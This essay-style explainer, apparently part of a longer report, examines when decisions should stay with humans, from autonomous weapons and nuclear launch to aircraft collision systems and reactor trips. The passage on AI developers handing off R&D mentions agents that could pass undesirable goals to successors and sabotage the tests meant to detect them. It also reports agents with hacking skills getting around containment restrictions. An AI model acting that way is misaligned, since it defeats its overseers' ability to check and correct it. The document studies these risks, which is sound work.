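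A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a harder case, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and experts must judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders. Deciding earlier gives humans more time to think, but less information about the situation in which the weapon will act.

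One argument for reserving these decisions for humans appeals to human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has judged it justified, and that a machine cannot make this judgment because it does not understand the value of a life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over humans. He later objected that autonomous weapons reduce their targets to numbers. Asaro and Heyns, like Weizenbaum, would object even if the machine chose the correct target.

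Critics reply that older weapons treat their victims no better. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without considering the worth of each person there. Asaro's supporters can answer that a human at least decided to fire there, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon into an area has also made a decision about that area. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out individual people, and weaker against those that attack a target a human has already identified.

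A different argument concerns responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make such mistakes, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict everything it will do. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. And no one can meaningfully punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths, and that using the weapon would therefore be wrong.

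The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* bases a similar argument on ordinary reactions to harm. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. If it never makes sense to resent a computer, nobody is to blame for a decision that a computer originates.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they take. An officer who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians has acted recklessly, whatever the weapon then hits. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that it matters more whether a weapon distributes risk fairly than whether someone is to blame for every death. Part of the gap in responsibility remains, because recklessness is usually a lesser offence than deliberately killing prisoners or civilians. But states could narrow it by making commanders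 or manufacturers liable for more of what their weapons do.

In *Autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommends that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and strictly regulate all others. The first kind is weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

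The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that limits on where these weapons may be used, and against what targets, are loosening.

The proposed ban on targeting people would still allow machines to kill people, since a weapon that sinks a warship may kill its crew. Dignity alone doesn't explain why sailors should have less protection than soldiers on foot. A more practical reason for the difference is that a warship is usually easier to identify as a lawful target than a person. Whether a person is a lawful target may depend on whether he is wounded or trying to surrender, and this can change within seconds.

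The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument on the other side, that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot would not have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was more certain of its target. It would not kill out of panic or revenge, and it might combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that violated the rules written into it.

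Arkin compared robots with real soldiers. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could be better, but it is not evidence that robots could do better. Arkin presented his claim as a research goal, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons while researchers find out whether the goal is achievable.

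### If the machine does better

If Arkin is right and a weapon kills half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battles, arguments based on the machine's incompetence fail. If people can also understand and predict what the weapon will do, the ICRC's objection to unpredictable weapons does not apply either.

The responsibility gap would remain, but it would be harder to treat as decisive. A state that kept soldiers in charge would accept more civilian deaths partly to have someone to blame for them. One purpose of blame is to prevent further wrongs, and in this case the machine would prevent more of them. Victims' families may also deserve an explanation and an apology, but a government could give both without a culprit.

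Evidence that machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do would not refute the dignity argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of deaths. Its supporters could point out that many people reject torture even when it might save lives. But the civilians who would die if soldiers kept control have dignity too, and most would presumably rather live than have a human make the decision. The argument may justify reserving the decision for humans if the difference in deaths is small or uncertain, but it seems much less convincing as an absolute rule if the difference is large and well established.

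*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes an absolute rule barring governments from using algorithms, however capable, for decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment in context. A human would have to be present in the act of deciding. This list seems too broad. An automatic speeding fine exercises coercive power, for example, but the driver can appeal and get the money back. Irreversibility is a better reason to reserve a decision for humans, because later review cannot repair an irreversible mistake.

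Moor's limit and Kuflik's background oversight are the easiest positions to defend when a machine decides better than people do. People can show that a machine is better only if they have chosen a standard and checked its results against it, and some decisions cannot be checked this way.

### Nuclear launch

A launch-on-warning system would fire nuclear missiles after sensors detected an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. Thompson argues that no machine should run such a system alone, because nobody can test the system realistically. Simulations would not be enough, because they leave out whatever their designers overlooked.

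A US early-warning radar exposed one such blind spot in 1960 when it raised an alert after picking up echoes from the rising moon. Thompson accepts some risk of this kind in an automated power grid, where a failure is inconvenient but would probably kill few people. He considers the risk intolerable with nuclear weapons. He also doubts that any human could reliably decide within eight minutes whether an attack was under way and retaliate.

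The best-known example of a human doing part of this job is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

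Petrov considered factors that were not built into the warning system, something Thompson thought a specialised machine could not do. A programmer could have written a rule about the expected size of an attack, but nobody had. Petrov was not certain, however, and later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He also could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack, so it is hard to know how close the world came to war.

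The incident doesn't prove that humans are reliable in such cases. A stronger argument for keeping them is that wrongly launching is worse than wrongly waiting. A country that wrongly waits may lose some of its weapons but still be able to retaliate, while one that wrongly launches may start a nuclear war. A human who hesitates is therefore useful if enough weapons would survive an attack.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. They proposed considering an AI system that would detect the attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. An enemy would then have less to gain from a surprise attack on the country's leaders. On this view, humans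 would still make the decision, but they would make it before the crisis, much as a crew chooses a torpedo's target before launching it.

Their title refers to a Soviet system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to most accounts, those officers still had to decide whether to fire. Petrov's false alarm would not have triggered a system that waits for nuclear explosions, but it might have triggered one that acts on warnings alone.

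Critics deny that the United States needs such a system. American missile submarines would probably survive a surprise attack, so a president could wait longer than a few minutes and still be able to respond. Developers also have no data from real nuclear wars on which to train an AI system, and an enemy or hacker might deceive it. Jack Shanahan, the general who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area in which he would pause before adding AI.

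The critics seem to have the better case. Lowther and McGiffin identify a real problem, but a country can gain time by protecting its leaders, communications and weapons. That gives it time to correct a false alarm, which an automatic launch does not. Their proposal would be more persuasive for a country with no forces that could survive a first strike.

### Decisions that AI developers might reserve

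AI companies face a version of this question because they increasingly use AI agents to develop new AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of this work to agents until no human is involved. It distinguishes between handing over the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions about it, including which research to pursue and whether to authorise major steps.

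Pistillo and colleagues use "non-delegable decisions" to mean major go/no-go decisions that a company commits to having humans make. If such a decision were wrong, its effects would be severe or hard to reverse. Candidates include starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents.

Some of these come close to the decision Moor wanted to reserve for humans. Training influences which goals an AI system will pursue, so an agent that controls its successor's training could influence those goals without anyone asking it to choose them. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with undesirable goals could pass them on to more capable systems and sabotage the tests meant to detect them.

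Anthropic has already handed much of its work, and much of the review of that work, to AI. It reports that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general request, while humans supervised and approved the results. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. Most of the unreviewed activity may be harmless, but such a small sample gives people little independent knowledge of what the agents are doing.

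Decision-making has been automated least. Public sources indicate that humans still set the general direction of research and make the major go/no-go decisions. But each human step slows an otherwise automated process, and competition gives companies a reason to remove it.

Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which major decisions the companies commit to reserving for humans, however capable their agents become. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions", but has not said which. Companies may have unpublished internal lists, but outsiders can't hold them to commitments that aren't public.

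A published list would not be enough if the humans merely approved whatever the agents proposed. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had secretly been assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They suggest that companies insert flawed proposals among the real ones and disclose how many of the flawed ones their staff reject. Companies should also report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for humans, since agents with strong hacking skills have already got around restrictions meant to contain them.

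## The case that some decisions should be kept from humans

Reserving a decision for humans is meant to stop machines from making it badly, but the same reasoning can favour the machine. If people keep cancelling a machine's good decisions, and others die as a result, it may be better to remove the power to cancel those decisions.

Moor argued against the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override, though he found it very plausible. He asked readers to imagine that tens of thousands of people die in accidents when humans drive, and that deaths, injuries and damage fall substantially when computers take over. If the accident rate soared when humans overrode the computers, Moor thought there would be a persuasive moral case for removing the override.

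Moor stipulated these facts, and real accident figures would be harder to interpret. People tend to override a machine when something already looks wrong, so crashes might often follow overrides even if every override helped. To prove Moor's point, someone would have to compare similar emergencies with and without human intervention.

The machine's average record can also mislead, because removing an override only matters when human and machine disagree. A machine that is right 99.9% of the time overall could still be wrong in most disputes, if people rarely step in without good reason. The severity of mistakes matters too. Suppose people override a machine 100 times, and the machine was right 95 times. If every wrong decision kills one person, removing the override saves 95 lives and loses five. But if each of the machine's mistakes kills 30 people, and each human mistake still kills one,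 removing the override saves 95 lives and loses 150.

The argument therefore depends on four conditions. There must be too little time for a human to check the decision. Designers must be able to define the correct action in advance, such as climbing away from a mountain. The machine must have proved better than humans in the cases where they disagree. The harm from mistaken actions must be tolerable, because sensors fail and the machine will sometimes act when it shouldn't. Automatic car braking and computers that could abort a take-off meet some of these conditions, but other systems come closer to meeting all four.

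### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Since a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, the company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It entered service on US F-16s in 2014.

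*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system decides when to act. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. It also scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance. If the predicted path would only just clear the ground, allowing for errors in the map and the prediction, the autopilot takes control and flies the recovery.

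The system waits until the last instant because preventing collisions is only its third priority, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, the software does not intervene if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, since it might pull the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing unless a collision is imminent, because pilots who experience repeated false recoveries will switch it off.

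Pilots resisted the system at first, but Skoog saw a "complete reversal" of opinion within weeks of its introduction, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would.

The system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The manufacturer benefits from a high count, but these saves are easier to establish than most safety claims. For example, Popular Science reports that two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in separate incidents in 2020. Both would almost certainly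 have died if the software had not taken over.

Even so, an F-16 pilot can interrupt a recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick, but cannot make the system wait for permission. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, recommend a similar arrangement for light aircraft, in which the system must work without the pilot's help but have a manual disconnect in case it activates wrongly. They accept a small risk that the system will cause a collision, because a pilot who is about to hit a mountain will probably die without it.

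Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a machine should sometimes act without asking, but it gives little reason to remove the pilot's override. An unconscious pilot can't press the paddle switch that overrides the system, so leaving the switch in place doesn't interfere with the recovery. Removing it would help only if a conscious pilot, perhaps a disoriented one, fought a correct recovery. It would also prevent a pilot from stopping a false recovery.

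### Reactor trip and Three Mile Island

Nuclear plants go further, with an automatic protection system that shuts down, or trips, the reactor if a measurement such as pressure or power leaves its permitted range. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the system cuts power to the magnetic devices that hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in within a few seconds. Several channels measure each quantity separately, and often two out of four must agree to trip the reactor, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

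Operators can shut down (trip) the reactor by hand at any time, but they cannot stop a trip that has begun. The engineering standard IEEE 603, which US regulations incorporate, requires any protective action that starts to run to completion. Only then may operators return the system to normal, and they must do so deliberately. This one-way authority is easy to defend, because an unnecessary trip loses some electricity output and strains the plant somewhat, while a failure to trip could destroy the reactor.

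Safety analysts also don't count on operators to act for a set period after an accident begins, so the automatic systems must be able to keep the plant safe on their own. Britain and Germany have traditionally set this period at about 30 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action. The delay gives operators time to work out what is happening before they need to act. But they are usually still allowed to act sooner, and they may make things worse.

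On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The indicator in the control room showed the signal to close the valve, not the valve's actual position. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water.

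The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. They had learned in training not to let it fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They didn't realise that the level was misleading and that the reactor was losing water. Less than five minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut back the remaining flow. Part of the core was later left without water, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on.

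Few real accidents come closer to Moor's example than Three Mile Island, where the operators overrode a correct automatic response and lost the reactor. But the commission also blamed poor training, a confusing control room and a failure to learn from an earlier incident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to send clearer instructions, but they had not reached Three Mile Island. Better instructions might have prevented the accident without taking any authority from the operators.

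Designers also could not safely have made the emergency pumps impossible to turn down, because too much cold water at high pressure can damage a reactor vessel. Someone or something has to determine when the reactor has enough water. A reactor trip has one correct end state, with the control rods in the core, but emergency cooling may need adjustment for hours.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let operators keep control of the pumps but limited when they could shut them off. Within about a week of the accident, it told similar plants to keep emergency injection running for at least 20 minutes and until the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could stop earlier only if the low-pressure pumps had reliably taken over.

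### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

At Three Mile Island, people overrode a machine. In the July 2002 midair collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, a crew received opposite orders from a human and a machine and had to choose between them.

A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone that night, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed late that a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were converging at the same height, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL aircraft to descend. The controller didn't know this and repeated his order. The Tupolev crew obeyed him, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

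In January 2001 a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets. German investigators found that the international rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

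Under this rule, a machine's instruction overrides a controller's, but the pilot can still refuse it in narrow circumstances. The US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, calls TCAS "a last-resort airborne system". That is a good reason to give it priority, because the controller's attempt to keep the aircraft apart has usually failed by the time TCAS issues an instruction.

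Coordination is another reason to limit human discretion. The two TCAS units pair their instructions, so a pilot who chooses a different manoeuvre may collide even if that choice would have been sensible for an aircraft on its own. Limiting discretion may therefore be right even if pilots are as good as the machine at choosing a manoeuvre, provided that everyone follows TCAS.

TCAS instructions are not always easy to follow. IFALPA notes that crews have only two and a half seconds to respond if TCAS strengthens or reverses its first instruction. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for research on air traffic management, found that pilots often did not respond in exactly the way TCAS is designed for. It studied whether linking TCAS to the autopilot on all types of aircraft would help. Airbus had already done this on some of its aircraft, including the A380, whose autopilot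 can fly the manoeuvre without any response from the pilot. The pilot can still intervene and fly it by hand.

### Hostile and incapacitated pilots

These systems mostly assume that the operator wants to avoid an accident. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The ground-proximity warning sounded, but it couldn't stop a pilot who intended to crash. The A320's hard protection didn't prevent the crash either, because it limits extreme manoeuvres and this was a controlled descent.

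The cockpit door had helped him because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines installed reinforced doors that someone in the cockpit could keep locked against everyone outside. These doors gave the last word to whoever was inside, on the assumption that an attacker would come from the cabin.

According to Scientific American's *Can Airlines Protect Passengers from Malfunctions and Misuse?*, several airlines responded by requiring at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. Others asked whether controllers on the ground should be able to take over. Bill Waldock, a professor of safety science, told the magazine that the biggest fear about remote control is that criminals could seize it. Remote control would prevent a pilot from crashing the aircraft alone, but it might let a hijacker do so without boarding.

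In AVweb's *The Uncrashable Airplane Is Within Reach*, the aerospace engineer Richard Anderson proposed adapting the F-16's ground-collision system for airliners and giving the aircraft the last word. He thought the technology was easy but recognised that the computer would also need final authority over the engines, the fuel and many other flight-critical commands. Otherwise, a pilot who could not steer into a mountain might shut down the engines or move fuel to where it would do harm. Anderson accepted that the result would be much like a drone with people on board.

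This expansion weakens his proposal. Climbing away from a mountain is almost always correct, but shutting down an engine can be either sabotage or the right response to a fire. To tell them apart, the computer would have to judge whether the fire was real or the pilot was lying, and the correct action would no longer be well defined.

False activations matter too, because deliberate crashes are rare. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. If a system that pilots could not switch off caused a crash once every ten million flights, it would cause about four crashes a year. Pilots are known or suspected to have deliberately crashed airliners only a handful of times in the past 30 years. In 2006, Boeing patented an autopilot that nobody on board could disengage, but airlines have not adopted it.

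Incapacitated pilots are a much easier problem. *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), notes that manufacturers increasingly equip aircraft with systems that can change course without the crew if the pilots are incapacitated. Garmin's Autoland, for example, can choose an airport and land there. In December 2025 it landed a small King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system engaged. They could have switched it off, and a system designed for unconscious pilots could have the same switch. Designers have a reason to remove it only if a pilot might be hostile or badly confused.

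### Compressed reaction time and Level 11

Some military writers think that the speed of modern weapons has made human judgment the weak point. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) imagines the destroyer USS *Nitze* sailing near a Chinese-held reef. Its Aegis defence system can fire by itself, but the captain has set it to require an operator's permission, as is normal in peacetime. When supersonic missiles approach, the crew have less than five seconds to respond after the alarm sounds, and the missiles hit the ship.

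A missile at Mach 3 travels about a kilometre every second, which leaves people little time to weigh evidence. Montgomery, then a US Navy commander, concludes that policies relying on human judgment are based on the false assumptions that people have time to use it and that it is better than the machine's. In Montgomery's view, a human in the loop cannot be the safeguard against a machine's uncertain performance.

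The scenario is fictional, and the captain could have chosen an automatic mode before the attack. That choice would have risked an accidental launch, which Montgomery accepts could look like an attack on China and lead to a wider conflict. A false missile launch could start a war or destroy a civilian aircraft, whereas a false reactor trip wastes electricity. The time pressure therefore meets one condition for excluding humans, but the danger of a false launch means that another condition, that false actions be tolerable, is not met.

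Crew members interviewed for Montgomery's paper distrusted Aegis in automatic operation. They did not fully understand how the rules they entered interacted. Weather or a nearby coast can also make radar show contacts that don't exist or miss ones that do. Montgomery therefore wants machines whose actions people can predict and trace before anyone relies on them in this way.

*Level 11 Automation* (Simpson, 2021), a set of slides on command and control theory, would add a level above the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 11 the "Computer Overrides Human", so the computer could cancel a human's action as well as ignore the human. Hard protection already does this for a few manoeuvres.

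Simpson argues more broadly that once computers reach a high level of cognition, whichever party best understands reality and how its decision will affect it should be encouraged to act. The principle is attractive because it favours neither humans nor machines as such, so it could give a human the last word in one situation and a computer in another.

But someone has to decide who understands the situation best. If the computer decides, it effectively has the last word in every dispute, including those in which it overestimates its understanding. If the human decides, the human can still overrule the computer. Tests could settle the question in advance for a narrow task such as avoiding terrain, but Simpson's standard is an understanding of "the totality of reality", which no test can measure. Simpson also lists a failure to recognize errors as one of two "nasty" failures of current technology,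 and a machine with that fault is a poor judge of whether it understands more than the human it would override.

### Whether designers have already decided

One objection is that none of these systems takes decisions away from humans, because humans designed them. Engineers chose the F-16's 5 g recovery, and regulators approved the limits at which a reactor automatically shuts down. On this view, when a machine overrides an operator, the people who set its rules have overruled that operator in advance.

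This is partly right. The machine's authority comes from people, who can withdraw it and remain responsible for having granted it. Moor stresses that this responsibility continues after the machine is in use, since nobody can sue a computer. He warns that economic pressure may discourage people from checking whether a machine serves their goals better than a human would.

But an operator who wants to stop a reactor trip still lacks ultimate authority, even though a human engineer gave that authority to the machine 20 years earlier. If human design were enough for human control, every machine people have ever built would be under human control, even one at level 10.

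People sometimes benefit from binding themselves in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he chose this for himself and knew what danger was coming, whereas designers of automated systems bind other people, in situations the designers may not have foreseen.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its data units began to send brief false readings of the angle at which the air met the wings. Airbus had programmed the flight-control computers to filter out false readings and to push the nose down if that angle became dangerously high. The filter failed on this pattern of errors. The aircraft pitched down sharply and did not respond at first when the captain pulled back on his stick. A second, smaller plunge followed a few minutes later. More than 100 people were injured,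 many because they hit the cabin ceiling.

Airbus's engineers had decided that a computer should be able to push the nose down to prevent a stall, but not that it should do so to an aircraft in normal level flight. Airbus later exercised human authority over the machine by redesigning the filter, but the captain had needed that authority during the flight.

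## Schemes that set authority by how abnormal the situation is

An unconscious F-16 pilot needs the computer to take control, but the Qantas captain needed to stop a computer that had taken control by mistake. A graded scheme is meant to handle both cases by letting the class of situation determine who decides. The simplest version has three classes: routine, where everything behaves as expected; caution, where something has departed from normal but there is still time to deal with it; and critical, where serious harm is close.

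These classes describe a type of scheme rather than one researcher's proposal, and designers often divide situations differently. Some designers give the machine more authority as the situation becomes more abnormal, and others give the human more.

### How a graded scheme works

Whatever its classes, a graded scheme repeats five steps for as long as the system is running:

1. The system monitors measurements such as temperature, speed or distance.
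2. It compares them with limits that people set in advance, and assigns the situation to a class.
3. It looks up who may make each decision in that class.
4. Depending on the answer, it acts, asks for approval or hands over control.
5. When the situation is back to normal, it returns authority to whoever had it before.

Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* gives an example of the first two steps. A system normally runs at between 10°C and 40°C and becomes dangerous at 80°C. It warns its operators at 60°C and enters a protective safe mode at 70°C. It also predicts how much time remains before an accident. If the temperature is 35°C and rising by 2°C a minute, it will reach 80°C in (80 − 35) / 2 = 22.5 minutes. Harel would let the operators overrule the machine while they have enough time, and let the machine overrule them only when they don't. If temperature and pressure give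 different predictions, the system uses the shorter time.

The predicted time left can matter more than the temperature. Suppose the operators need five minutes to find and correct a fault. If the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, they have five minutes left at 70°C, so the safe-mode limit is about right. If it rises by 8°C a minute, they have five minutes left at 40°C, which is still in the normal range, and only 75 seconds left at 70°C. A scheme based only on temperature would intervene too late in the second case. But the prediction assumes a steady rise, so if the rise speeds up, the operators will have less time than predicted.

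The system can also monitor the operator. Inagaki describes designs that estimate the operator's workload from signs such as heart rate or pupil size, and give some tasks to the machine when the workload gets too high. This adapts to the individual, but people may dislike being monitored, and the measurements may reveal an overload only after the person needed help. A simpler design shifts tasks to the machine when a predefined critical event occurs, such as an engine failure, but it treats a calm operator and an overwhelmed one alike.

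The table that the system consults in step 3 has to specify exactly what the machine may do, because a transfer of authority can be very narrow. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity warning sounded. The pilots applied full thrust and pulled up, but did not retract the speed brakes (wing panels that slow the aircraft) they had extended earlier. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki suggests that in such a case the computer could reasonably retract the brakes, overriding an old command to carry out the pilots' latest one, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

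Similar limits exist in software that runs computer services. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) notes that a controller may have authority to carry out one recovery action that people approved beforehand, even if it cannot diagnose faults in general. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action in software security. It attributes most disputes about human oversight to confusion between approving each action and setting limits in advance on what the machine may do.

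Returning authority to the human needs a separate rule. If the machine took over at 70°C and gave control back as soon as the temperature fell below that, control would switch back and forth whenever the temperature hovered around the limit. Engineers usually avoid this by setting a lower limit for the return, say 60°C. The human must also be ready, so the machine should normally keep control until someone confirms that they have taken over. Harel adds that operators who see that the machine is wrong should be able to take over quickly but not by accident, for example with a control that needs both hands.

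Control can also change hands outside a graded scheme. In one of Inagaki's examples, pilots have prepared for an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. They have to fly by hand, but no rule about abnormality transferred control to them. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) draws a similar distinction between adaptive automation, which changes by itself when some measurement changes, and adaptable automation, which the human has to change. Sheridan observed that aviation had very little adaptive automation at the time.

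### Cockpit alerts rank urgency, not authority

Airline pilots already work with three classes of abnormality, but these classes have a different purpose. US certification rules for large aircraft, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), rank alerts as follows:

- A warning is for conditions that the crew must notice and respond to immediately.
- A caution is for conditions that they must notice immediately but can respond to later.
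- An advisory is for conditions that they must be aware of and may have to respond to later.

Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound.

The rule doesn't specify who decides what to do. According to guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), alerts are meant to attract the pilot's attention. A warning to pull up is equally urgent in an airliner and in an F-16, but in most airliners the manoeuvre is left to the pilot, while the F-16 flies it automatically if the pilot does not.

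A designer could turn the alert classes into a graded scheme by specifying who decides in each class, but this might give authority to the wrong party. In October 1996, cleaners at Lima left tape over the ports that an Aeroperú Boeing 757 used to measure air pressure. The aircraft took off at night with false altitude and speed readings, and its crew received contradictory warnings for almost half an hour before it crashed into the sea, killing all 70 people on board. A rule that gave the computer control whenever serious warnings sounded would have left it flying the aircraft on false readings.

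### More authority for the machine when time is short

Inagaki began developing situation-adaptive autonomy in the 1990s. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, describe it as automation that can change its own level during operation and, when time is critical, can have the authority to decide. If an engine failed early in the take-off roll, such a system could recommend stopping and wait for the pilots to approve. Close to V1, the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying, it could make the decision itself. Inagaki used probability models to estimate when it is better for the system to act than to warn the pilots.

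The scheme lets the machine start the trade because a human may be too busy to do so. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who argued in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. Someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor the machine could probably do the task without it.

Laboratory experiments give this argument some support. Inagaki reports that Harris and colleagues compared people who switched on the automation themselves with people whose computer did it for them. Switching it on themselves was less useful when the workload might change suddenly, and tired people were less likely to do it, even when they were supposed to. But when Hancock and colleagues let people choose when to use automation, those people managed one of their tasks more efficiently. Perhaps the computer should switch on the automation only when an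 overload comes suddenly, though none of these experiments put anyone in real danger.

The best level for an emergency also depends on the designers' goal. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Level 6, which gives operators a limited time to veto an action, had the shortest expected response time, while level 7, which allows no veto, had the lowest mental workload. A designer who wanted both would have to compromise. Real operators might also behave differently from simulated ones.

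Sheridan notes that in any such scheme it is hard to decide how long the machine should wait before taking control. It may be unable to prevent the accident if it waits too long, or may interrupt a human who was about to do the right thing if it acts too soon. The F-16's ground-collision system can wait until the last instant because its recovery is always much the same and takes a predictable time. A machine that must first diagnose an unfamiliar fault can't calculate the last safe moment as easily.

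People also have to accept the arrangement, and Itoh and colleagues did not assume that they would. F-16 pilots came to accept the automated system in their aircraft, but it rarely interferes and they can interrupt it.

### PACT, an agreement made before the flight

Around 2000, British defence researchers led by Robert Taylor developed a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). The pilot gives acceptance before a mission by assigning each task one of six levels, which forms a kind of contract with the computer.

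| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, at call | Gives advice if the pilot asks | Decide and act |
| 2, advisory | Gives advice without being asked | Accept or reject the advice |
| 3, in support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it | Authorise or refuse the action |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revoke the action |
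| 5, automatic | Acts by itself | Interrupt |

The levels become a graded scheme when the pilot also agrees to rules for changing them in flight. For instance, a pilot might keep decoy release at level 2 on the way to the target, but let it rise to level 4 if the aircraft detects an incoming missile. The pilot can then concentrate on flying while the computer releases the decoys.

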